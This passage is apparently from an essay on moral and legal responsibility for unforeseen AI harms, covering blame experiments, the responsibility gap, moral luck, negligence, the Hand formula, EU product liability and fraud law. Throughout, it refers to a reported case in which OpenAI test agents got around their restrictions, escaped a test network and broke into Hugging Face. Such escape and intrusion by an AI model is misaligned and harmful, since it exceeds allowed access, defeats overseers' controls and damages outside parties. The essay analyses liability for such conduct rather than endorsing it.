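Few experiments have varied the developer's knowledge. Carro and Lagnado came closest to doing so in their two stories that include a developer. In one, pre-release tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, and the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer hadn't done enough testing by current standards, and experts said the developer could have anticipated the failure with proper tests.

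The first developer resembles the reckless director of the photo-caption company, and the second resembles the negligent one. Participants rated the first developer as much better able to foresee the harm, at 81 against 62 for the second. But they blamed the two about equally, at 78 and 82, and the small difference could easily be chance. People seem to think that failing to check is as bad as checking and ignoring the result.

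The stories also had different users, so it would be premature to conclude that the developer's knowledge had no effect. The developer that ignored its test result appeared with a criminal who ordered the hack, while the one that tested too little appeared with a user who had only asked for money. The criminal may have drawn blame away from the first developer and hidden a real effect of knowledge. To find out, researchers would need to pair each developer with each kind of user.

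None of the stories included a developer that ran every reasonable test and found nothing, so the ratings can't show whether people would excuse a developer for an unavoidable surprise, which is what developers usually claim. Carro and Lagnado also point out that participants may have had only a general kind of harm in mind, not this particular theft, when they rated what the developer could foresee. People who rated foreseeability at 81 may therefore have been answering a much broader question than an investigator needs to ask.

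### Companies and individuals

People talk about companies as if they had some kinds of mental states but not others. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people think it sounds natural to say that a corporation intends or believes something, but odd to say that it feels upset.

People also seem to expect more of companies than of individuals. In 1989 Valerie Hans and David Ermann told people about workers who fell ill from toxic waste while clearing a piece of land. The employer was either Mr. Jones or the Jones Corporation, and the facts were otherwise the same. People judged the corporation more harshly and considered it more reckless. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Hans's later research didn't support the common explanation that jurors want to take money from whoever has the most. Jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct, but they were also more suspicious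 of the injured people who sued them.

This needn't be prejudice. On the path model, people blame whoever was obliged and able to prevent the harm, and a corporation can usually afford inspections that Mr. Jones can't. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer with hundreds of researchers. But Nguyen and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people attributed fairly similar blame and mental states to a human, a group and a robot.

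All of these stories describe the company as if it were a single person. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that "the developer" had discovered a dangerous ability, but they weren't told which employees had discovered it. Someone who thinks of OpenAI this way will conclude that it knew about the agents' message board and ignored it, although that knowledge was scattered among its staff.

### Judging a developer

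Telling people to ignore the outcome doesn't work well, so it is better not to tell them the outcome where possible. Someone assessing the June 27 decision could give experienced engineers the notes from that alert, along with notes from 30 others that came to nothing, and ask which tests they would have stopped. If most would have stopped this one, OpenAI's staff made a poor decision by the standards of their profession. If few would have, OpenAI's later statements about what it should have done would be weaker evidence of carelessness, because the company wrote them knowing the outcome.

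It also helps to ask separately what a developer knew, whether it wanted the result and what it did to prevent it, rather than whether it acted "intentionally", because people disagree about what that word covers. Each of the three questions can be answered from documents.

The experiments are a poor guide to what a court or regulator will decide. Participants read a few paragraphs in which every fact is certain, whereas in real cases the two sides dispute what the developer knew. Malle and colleagues warn that people with so little information will read meaning into every detail. Most participants were also members of the public who answered alone and online. Nguyen and colleagues taught their mock jurors simple legal tests for fault, but the jurors never heard opposing lawyers or discussed the case with each other.

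Professional training alone doesn't remove hindsight bias. In 2001 Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich described a lawsuit to 167 American federal magistrate judges and asked which of three rulings an appeals court had been most likely to make. The judges tended to pick whichever ruling the researchers had told them was the real one. In real cases, though, judges have to give reasons that a higher court can check, and regulators can spend months examining a company's records. Experiments with short written scenarios can't show how much those safeguards help.

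Participants also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. The developer that ignored its own test result received an average blame rating of 78, with a standard deviation of 29, so some participants must have thought it deserved much less. Juries drawn from the same people could reach quite different verdicts depending on who served.

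## Moral responsibility for what nobody foresaw

Experiments can show whom people blame, but not whether those people are right. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that most philosophers think a person is to blame only if they had enough control over what they did and were sufficiently aware of what they were doing and what might come of it. A developer that says it couldn't have known what its model would do is denying that it had this awareness, and perhaps that it had enough control.

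### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn will do some harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what to expect, and if the machine does something else, the fault is the manufacturer's.
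3. A learning machine follows rules that it picked up from data and experience. The manufacturer didn't write those rules, can't read them, and can't predict what they will lead to in a particular situation. Neither can the operator.
4. Some of the harm these machines do is therefore nobody's responsibility.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift in an office tower learns by trial and error where to wait for passengers. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve on the whole, but it couldn't have predicted this wait.

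The weak point is the third premise, which is true only of narrowly described events. The manufacturer couldn't foresee that this executive would get stuck on this day, but it could easily foresee that a lift that learns from its mistakes would sometimes strand someone. It could also have added a rule that nobody waits more than five minutes. Matthias replies in a footnote that statistical knowledge is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. That reply seems inadequate. A company that knows one in a thousand of its kettles will catch fire is to blame for the fires, even if it can't predict which ones will.

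Matthias was also thinking largely of machines that keep learning after delivery. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so its developer can at least test the same model that customers will use.

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Its programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and a truly autonomous machine can make choices that nobody predicted. The commanding officer didn't control its decision. Sparrow thinks blaming the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders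 to control them but are too young to bear the blame themselves. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for its deaths.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for the machine in advance. This would ensure that somebody faced the consequences, but volunteering to take the blame doesn't put a person at fault. Sparrow's exception for negligence matters more for AI developers. OpenAI staff had seen agents get around their restrictions before the Hugging Face intrusion, so there is a case for negligence to examine before concluding that there is a responsibility gap.

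### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

People blame a drunk driver who hits a cyclist, even if he was incapable of steering at the time, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this way of assigning blame tracing. Similarly, a developer may be unable to predict what its model will do next, but it chose to build the model, connect it to a network and release it, knowing the model was unpredictable. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling lifts that learn without a proper warning, although he treats this as a separate matter.

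Tracing works only if the earlier choice was wrong at the time and the harm was foreseeable enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think the person must have had a very specific kind of event in mind, while John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think a general idea is enough. Which view is right determines whether blaming OpenAI depends on the narrow or the broad description of the Hugging Face attack. The general view is more plausible, since the drunk driver can be blamed for hitting a cyclist without having pictured one. But foreseeing only that "something might go wrong" can't be enough for blame, or every release of anything would count as a fault.

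Tracing also fails when the earlier choice was reasonable. If a developer tested its model thoroughly and the expected benefits justified the remaining risk, there is no fault to trace the harm back to.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of *distributed* responsibility would avoid this problem by making everyone who contributed to the harm fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) considers this idea for people who build AI hacking tools, but points out that contributing to a harm isn't ordinarily enough for blame, because the toolmakers must also have been able to foresee and prevent it. Tracing therefore makes the gap much smaller, but there are still some harms nobody is to blame for.

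### Answering for harm and repairing it

"Responsibility" has several senses, and it can be missing in one sense but not in others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four problems: nobody may deserve blame, nobody may be able to explain a decision to the person it affected, public bodies may be unable to account for their decisions, and engineers may not know or be able to meet their duties beforehand.

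In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener focuses on the duty to explain. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks he owes the parents an answer, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. The answer may be short, as long as he acknowledges his part and explains what care he took.

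With AI, many people may owe such an answer. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because the software's mistake and the tyres' poor grip occur together. Neither Carol nor Dan is at fault, but both must answer for the crash. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

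Kiener's argument is a good reply to part of Matthias's. Matthias defined responsibility as either owing an explanation or being a fair target for feelings such as resentment. Kiener shows that people can owe explanations for harm they had no way to foresee, but he doesn't show that anyone deserves resentment. Abundant responsibility also creates a practical problem. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for AI agents may become so diffuse that it loses its force. If forty people each owe a victim an explanation, the victim may get forty accounts of small technical decisions and still not learn why the accident happened.

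A duty to repair the damage can also exist without fault. Someone who faints in a shop and breaks a vase has done nothing wrong, but it would be decent to offer to pay. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that people who fail to do what they had reason to do still have reason to do the next best thing, so a parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow. The philosopher Trystan Goetze has similarly proposed that developers take responsibility for their systems because they are morally entangled with what those systems do. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places this position between denying that there is a responsibility gap and despairing over it.

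Even if OpenAI had been blameless, it would have owed Hugging Face help with the damage and an account of what its agents did. The people harmed should also have some say in which questions get answered. The outside review of OpenAI's agents, for example, didn't cover the company's safeguards.

### Is the gap new, and does it matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If people can trace the harm to a human, they can blame that human. If they can't, and the machine isn't the sort of thing one can blame, then it is a mistake to demand that someone take the blame, so there is no gap. The second half of this argument mostly redescribes the problem that worried Matthias, because the victim's family still has nobody to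 blame.

Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant offer better support for the claim that the gap isn't new. They point out in *Find the Gap* that people constantly act without full knowledge or control, and that if this ruled out responsibility, responsibility among humans wouldn't make sense either. Parents, doctors and generals all make choices whose results they can't predict in detail.

Peter Königs accepts that there are responsibility gaps but thinks they need not be a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne's argument is about what the words mean, but an example suggests that Königs is at least partly right. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, 60 of them through carelessness, while driverless cars would kill 10, with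 nobody at fault for any of those deaths. Most people would choose the driverless cars despite the responsibility gap.

The example assumes that the cars' makers couldn't have known more than they did. But a developer decides how hard to look for dangerous abilities, and looking costs money. If ignorance were always an excuse, a developer could avoid blame by testing less.

### When ignorance is itself a fault

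Ignorance excuses people only if they aren't to blame for it. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999) gives the example of a walker who strays onto private land. He is blameless if he watched for signs and saw none, even though he could have looked up the boundaries at a municipal office. He is to blame if there were signs and he was too careless to notice them. His ignorance is his fault only if he had a duty to find out. Rosen adds that an expert trusted with a high-stakes decision may be at fault for not knowing something that was extremely difficult to know. This makes ignorance a weaker excuse for an AI company than for a walker.

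Zimmerman, in 1997, and Rosen, in later work, drew from this the radical conclusion that a great deal of ordinary blame is probably unjustified. Nobody can simply decide what to believe, so people can be blamed for ignorance only because of something they did or failed to do earlier, such as throwing away a manual unread. But that failure also deserves blame only if the person knew it was wrong. If they didn't, we have to look for an even earlier failure, and so on. The chain can end only at a moment when someone knew that what they were doing was wrong, all things considered, and did it anyway. Such moments are probably rare and hard to prove.

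Most philosophers think this argument goes wrong somewhere, but they disagree about where. George Sher describes a mother who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A crisis at the school distracts her for hours, and she returns to find the dog unconscious. She seems to be to blame, though she never knowingly did anything wrong and bears the dog no ill will. Sher thinks it is enough that she should have remembered the dog and was able to. FitzPatrick argues in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* that people are to blame for their ignorance if it comes from vices such as laziness, arrogance or lack of curiosity and they could reasonably have been expected to do better. Neil Levy objects that people who can't see their own arrogance have no reason, from their own point of view, to correct it.

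The imaginary company whose caption-writing model helped a stalker shows where these views differ. In the first two versions below, the training photographs had their locations attached, but the director approved a list of tests copied from the previous model. None of those tests checked whether the model could find locations.

| What happened before release | If blame requires a knowing fault | If failing to notice is enough |
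|---|---|---|
| The director was busy and never wondered what else the model could do | Not to blame | To blame |
| The director thought, "It's wrong not to check what else it can do," but skipped the check to launch by Friday | To blame | To blame |
| The training data contained no locations, and the director ran every test a careful company would | Not to blame | Not to blame |

Zimmerman and Rosen would blame the busy director only if the oversight traced back to an earlier choice the director knew was wrong, such as refusing safety training while aware that this might leave such risks unnoticed. Sher could blame the director without finding such a choice, because the evidence was available and the director was capable of seeing what it meant. FitzPatrick would ask whether the director was incurious or had, for example, been caring for a dying parent that month.

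The knowing-fault view is hard to accept when applied to someone whose job includes looking for dangers. Under this view, a director who cares too little about safety to consider it is less blameworthy than one who worries about it but gives in to a deadline. Its defenders can reply that this is unpleasant but fair, because the careless director never had a chance to choose differently.

The dispute may matter less in practice for AI developers than for most people. Alexander Guerrero, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless argue that being aware of a real risk can be enough for blame, even if the person doesn't believe they are doing wrong. Large AI companies say publicly that new models may have abilities their tests miss, so they can hardly claim that the possibility never occurred to them. Given such a general worry, it is reasonable to expect them to search broadly for unexpected abilities,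 with an effort that fits the size of the risk.

### Two careful developers

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, release similar models. Each spent three months on the same tests, found nothing alarming and installed the same safeguards. For each model, there is a 1% chance that a user will discover an ability the testers missed and use it to shut down a hospital's computers. This happens with Alder's model but not with Birch's.

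Many people accept that nobody should be judged for what they can't control. Alder and Birch controlled the same things and handled them equally well, so by that principle they deserve the same judgement. But Alder will get most of the criticism. Williams and the American philosopher Thomas Nagel drew attention to this conflict in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines moral luck as a case in which one can correctly judge a person for something that depends significantly on factors beyond their control.

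One response is that moral luck does not exist, and that people who blame Alder more are showing outcome bias. Zimmerman holds this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, he thinks the consequences of a wrong decision add nothing to the blame for making it, even if the person foresaw them. Williams thought that results matter in another way. The blameless lorry driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which differs from a bystander's sadness because the driver caused the harm. Together with Kiener's argument, this explains most of the difference between the two companies. Alder has to face the hospital, explain itself and help repair the damage, and Birch doesn't, although both deserve equal blame.

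If both companies had skipped the tests, both would have been negligent, and Birch would deserve as much blame as Alder even though its model hurt nobody. Outsiders would probably never find out about Birch's negligence. Similarly, any developer that left open a comparable route out of its test network in 2026, despite similar warnings, was as careless as OpenAI, whether or not its agents found the route.

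Basing blame only on people's intentions and the care they take would not remove luck from it, because, as Nagel argued, luck affects those too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* lists the four kinds he identified: luck in how things turn out, in the circumstances people face, in their character, and in the causes that led to their actions. Anthropic, for example, was lucky in its circumstances when it searched its records for break-ins, because OpenAI had already disclosed one, while OpenAI had no such prompt from another company. If blame required the absence of all luck, hardly anyone would deserve any, so it is more sensible to allow for differences in circumstances than to try to eliminate them.

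### Many hands

In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He argued for judging each official by what that person did and knew, rather than blaming only the person at the top, who may have known nothing, or everyone together, which tends to mean that no one in particular is held responsible.

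Different OpenAI staff dealt with the warning signs in May, June and July, and each group may have a partial excuse. But a group decision has a true responsibility gap only if nobody is individually responsible for it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a counterfactual test for this, roughly whether someone could have prevented the outcome. The on-call staff might well have prevented the break-in by advising in June that the tests stop, so the number of people involved doesn't by itself excuse everyone.

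Sometimes, though, a company's procedure produces a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose three managers must decide whether to release a model, and all agree that it is safe only if the testing was thorough and the safeguards work.

| | Was the testing thorough? | Do the safeguards work? | Is it safe to release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of testing | Yes | No | No |
| Head of security | No | Yes | No |
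| Head of product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on the testing and the safeguards separately and the company releases the model when both pass, it will release a model that two of the three managers consider unsafe. All three may have voted honestly and on good evidence. This is a version of the discursive dilemma, which the philosopher Christian List and others have studied. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that if a procedure like this has no responsibility gap and doesn't split responsibility into fragments, one person must dictate the result. A company could therefore make one manager solely responsible for releases, but then the other managers couldn't stop that person's mistakes.

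### Blaming the company itself

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can deserve blame in its own right. To deserve it, the company must face a morally important choice, be able to understand the options and get evidence about them, and control which one it takes. The company in the table could meet all three conditions. Its conclusion that the release was safe was not simply the view of most of its managers.

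Pettit's real example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left Zeebrugge, Belgium, in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry criticised members of the crew but also found carelessness at every level of the company. Managers had dismissed captains' requests for a light on the bridge showing whether the doors were closed. Blaming only the man who should have closed the doors would leave out much of what went wrong.

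Some philosophers object that a company acts only through people, so if its procedure is bad, tracing should lead to whoever designed it or failed to fix it. This is often true, and a good reason to keep looking for individuals. But the designers may have left years ago, or may have had no reason to expect the combination of events that followed. Others object that a company can't feel guilt, much as Sparrow says that a machine can't suffer. But a company can recognise a mistake, compensate the victims and change how it works, which are among the main things people want from blame.

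The most practical worry about blaming a company is that a fine may cost an engineer who gave a warning as much as the manager who ignored it. Managers may also be happy to let the company take the blame for them. List and Pettit answer that blaming a company doesn't replace blaming its members.

On this account, OpenAI can't easily excuse itself by saying that its knowledge was scattered. The company only needed to be able to get the evidence, which it could have done by asking its own teams what they had seen.

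*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* reports List's later suggestion that some AI systems might be responsible in the way that group agents are. That would fill Matthias's responsibility gap by blaming the machine. But today's AI systems have no money of their own and can't decide how their developers will train the next model, so the company would still have to compensate anyone harmed and decide what to change in training.

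## Foreseeability, knowledge and deception in law

A judge has to decide whether the person suing has proved every part of a recognised legal claim, and can do so without settling what philosophers dispute about blame. Those parts differ from claim to claim, so a developer's honest surprise at what its model did will usually defeat a fraud claim and sometimes a negligence claim, but may make no difference to a claim over a defective product.

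### Foreseeability in a negligence claim

Negligence is one of the main claims open to Americans injured by someone else's carelessness. They must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the breach and the injury were closely enough connected (proximate cause). In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) explains that foreseeability matters for duty, breach and proximate cause. In one example, a hospital lets an AI agent schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies.

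A judge decides whether a defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone standing where she was. The dissenting judge thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that a jury should decide whether an injury is too remote.

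American states still disagree about whether foreseeability should affect duty. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it when they decide whether a duty exists. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against it, while New York courts look closely at the facts of each case. In a state like New York, the developer of the hospital's agent could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular scheduling error. If the judge agreed, no jury would consider how carefully the developer had tested the agent.

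The jury normally decides whether a developer breached its duty of care. Jurors compare what the developer did with what a reasonable developer would have done, considering how likely and how serious the harm was and what precautions were available. They don't have to find that anyone could have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example in which two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent, though the second driver will owe far more in damages.

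The jury also decides proximate cause, by asking whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk the defendant created. Courts have sometimes been generous to claimants on this question. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable. Other claims have failed because the type of injury or the chain of events was too unexpected. The hospital case should be easier, since death from delayed surgery is an obvious risk of bad scheduling.

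### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. When the case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, reached a federal appeals court in 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for deciding when a failure to take a precaution is negligent. Reasonable care requires the precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

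Suppose a test network with no internet connection would cost a developer $2 million, and an attack on another company would cause a loss of $500 million. The claimant's lawyer describes the attack as "some unauthorised access to an outside system", with a probability of 1%. The developer's lawyer describes it as "this exact sequence of steps", with a probability of 0.01%.

| Description of the event | P | P × L | Does reasonable care require spending $2 million? |
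|---|---|---|---|
| Some unauthorised access | 1% | $5 million | Yes |
| This exact sequence | 0.01% | $50,000 | No |

The precaution is worth its cost whenever P is above 0.4%, so the level of description decides the case, although nobody disputes what happened.

The claimant's description is better because an isolated network would block every route out, including the one the agents found. If there are 100 mutually exclusive sequences, each with a 0.01% chance of happening, the network prevents a 1% risk. The developer's lawyer counts the full cost of the precaution but only a hundredth of its benefit. The narrow description would be right for a precaution that blocks only one route, such as repairing a single program.

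But a claimant who broadens the description must also adjust the loss. Most unauthorised access does little damage. If nine out of ten cases cost $1 million and only the tenth costs $500 million, the expected loss is

0.9% × $1 million + 0.1% × $500 million = $509,000

and the $2 million network is no longer worth building for this reason alone. A claimant can't combine the probability of any mishap with the cost of the worst one.

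Cheap precautions are much easier to justify. If pausing its hacking test on June 27 would have cost OpenAI $100,000, the pause would have been worthwhile as long as the chance of the same $500 million loss was above 0.02%. After what responders had found that day, it would be hard to argue that the chance was lower.

Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and nobody can measure P for an event that has never happened. Some scholars also reject the approach for physical injuries. Abungu cites Gregory Keating, who argues that people should avoid injuring others as far as they reasonably can, even when a precaution costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent. The formula is still useful because using it requires each side to specify which event it means.

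### Unpredictability as a design choice

Many legal scholars worry that negligence law will fail for AI because developers can truthfully say they didn't foresee what their systems would do. Abungu replies that developers made their systems unpredictable. Engineers design a component by specifying its inputs and outputs and leaving out everything else. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, plans for water and beans to go in and coffee to come out, but ignores where the beans come from. Abungu calls such decisions abstraction choices. AI developers choose enormous neural networks over simpler models that people can understand because the networks perform better. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model find its own way to earn it. Abungu concludes that a company shouldn't be able to avoid liability by citing the unpredictability that results from these choices.

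He considers three replies developers might make. The first is that large networks are unpredictable by nature, whatever their designers intend. He answers that knowingly choosing such a network is still a choice. Developers might also point to their research on understanding models, but he regards this as trying to repair a problem after putting performance first. Finally, they might say that the whole industry builds models this way. Courts have long held that an industry's customs can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time.

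Abungu is right that developers choose to accept this risk, and his argument resembles the philosophers' idea of tracing blame to an earlier decision. But he exaggerates how much choice developers have. The more transparent alternatives he mentions, decision trees and rule-based systems, cannot write software or hold a conversation. The developer of a general-purpose agent can only accept that it will be unpredictable, limit what it can reach, or not build it. Whether the developer chose reasonably depends on the risks and benefits, which the jury weighs when it decides on breach.

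His proposed reform is more modest than his argument might suggest. Where courts now examine duty case by case, he wants judges to treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent. Where courts already presume a duty, he wants them to set it aside only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security. The heart patient's family would then be able to establish a duty without showing that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error. They would still have to prove that the developer had been careless and that its carelessness was closely enough connected to the death.

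Abungu supports easing the claimant's burden by citing cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose conduct had made the facts hard to establish. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit him, so the court required each hunter to show that the shot wasn't his. The case only partly supports Abungu's proposal, because the court already knew that both hunters had been careless, whereas Abungu would help claimants before anyone had shown that the developer was careless.

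Two other scholars agree that foreseeing the general kind of harm should be enough. Gabriel Weil (2024) applies this idea to proximate cause, where he expects courts to have trouble with misuse and complicated failures of alignment. He would also impose liability without fault for the most dangerous AI development. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks existing law needs only targeted refinements, because AI resembles traditional products more than critics assume. For example, it can be hard to prove that an AI system caused an injury, but courts already face this problem in medical malpractice cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment. Of the three, Abungu makes the strongest case for changing the duty stage, because broader rules on proximate cause don't help a claimant whose case fails at that stage.

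The most obvious objection to broad foreseeability is that it could make developers liable for almost anything. Cardozo warned in 1931 that if careless accountants had to compensate everyone who relied on their figures, their liability would have no clear limit in amount, time or number of claimants. A model with hundreds of millions of users presents the same problem. Abungu limits his proposal to personal injury, which excludes purely financial losses, and leaves breach and proximate cause unchanged. These limits answer most of the objection, but they also exclude Hugging Face's loss of credentials and data and its clean-up costs.

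Another objection, from Keating and Dilan Esper, is that holding people responsible for harms they can't foresee is unfair and useless, because they can't take precautions against them. This would be persuasive if Abungu wanted to abolish foreseeability, but under his proposal jurors would still consider it when deciding on breach. Abungu also responds to the worry that liability will discourage useful inventions by pointing out that careful developers could still win. But they would have to pay for a longer lawsuit first, and small companies might settle cases they would have won.

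### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. If a demolition company's explosives break a neighbour's windows, the company pays, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, but foreseeability still matters because they usually ask whether the activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. A developer whose model had an ability nobody suspected could still argue that its work hadn't seemed abnormally dangerous.

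Product liability is the more common route. A manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a bottle, makes one item worse than its design, and the maker is liable even if its inspections were excellent. A design defect affects every item. In many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to a negligence test. In 2015 Florida's highest court instead endorsed judging a product by whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That test is worse for a developer surprised by its own system, because consumers can expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide even if its maker did not foresee that it would.

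AI doesn't fit these categories well. Every copy of a model is identical, so a dangerous answer looks like a design defect, but nobody designed the answer. Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would remove the need to prove that a better design existed. Courts may not treat AI as a product at all, though Abungu thinks they are increasingly willing to. He cites, among other cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed in May 2025.

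The European Union settled that question in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product, with an exception for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. If a maker defies a court order to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

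Makers escape liability, however, if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter what a particular developer knew or how much it could afford to spend on testing. In 1997 the European Court of Justice added that knowledge counts only if it was accessible. The court's adviser gave the example of a discovery published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to have read.

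The defence would probably fail if another laboratory had published a prompting method that would have revealed the dangerous ability, even if the developer had never tried that method. The relevant period also includes any time the product stays under the maker's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and can update it therefore can't rely only on what scientists knew on the day of release.

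Whether a risk counts as known also depends on how generally it is described. Before 1991, British doctors gave some patients blood infected with hepatitis C. The blood service knew that donated blood could carry the virus but had no test to identify the infected bags. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court rejected the defence because the general risk was known. In 1999 a Dutch court had accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV that no test could have detected. If courts follow the English approach, AI developers will be in a weak position, because they say publicly that their models may have dangerous abilities that tests miss. Under the Dutch approach, they could argue that no existing test would have found the ability that caused the harm.

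European countries can also opt out of the defence. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether, while Spain excluded it for food and medicines. The new directive lets countries keep such rules and introduce new ones, but any new rules must be limited to specific categories of products, serve a public interest and be proportionate. A developer could therefore have the defence in one country but not in another for the same model and the same injury.

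The directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it, for injuries, damage to property and loss of data that they don't use professionally. OpenAI was also still testing the model that led the attack and hadn't put it on the market.

### Which claims require a state of mind

A company can break a law against deceptive practices without intending to mislead anyone, even though people often use "deceive" to mean lying. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI includes claims that require different states of mind.

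| Claim | What the claimant must prove about the developer's mind | Does honest surprise help the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | It knew that a statement was false, or didn't care whether it was true | Usually |
| Gross negligence | It consciously disregarded a serious danger | Usually |
| Negligence | Nothing, but a reasonable developer would have recognised the risk | Only if reasonable care wouldn't have revealed the danger |
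| Deceptive practice | Nothing, except that civil penalties in Florida require that it knew or should have known | Little |
| Defective product | Nothing | Little, except where the law requires a foreseeable risk |

In Florida, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. The state can collect civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation it shows was "willful". A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so carelessness is enough. California's Unfair Competition Law similarly treats a business practice as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, even if the company believed what it said.

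Real fraud is much harder to prove, because Florida's highest court lists knowledge that a statement was false among its elements. Florida alleges that OpenAI knew, "or should have known", that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but "should have known" describes carelessness. The state would have a stronger case with a document showing that someone at OpenAI knew.

A developer's ignorance can also count against it. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), Britain's House of Lords held that a person commits fraud by making a false statement without caring whether it's true, and American courts follow a similar rule. Suppose a company announces that its model can't give instructions for making explosives, but has never tested this. If the model does give them, the company can truthfully say it was surprised, but it vouched for something it knew it hadn't checked.

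A specific assurance is a stronger basis for a claim than a vague one, because courts generally treat vague praise as something no sensible buyer relies on. OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission is therefore a weak basis. "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which Florida also quotes, is more specific. OpenAI's description of its test network as "highly isolated" is more useful to a claimant than either, because investigators can compare it with how the network was set up.

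### What a company knows

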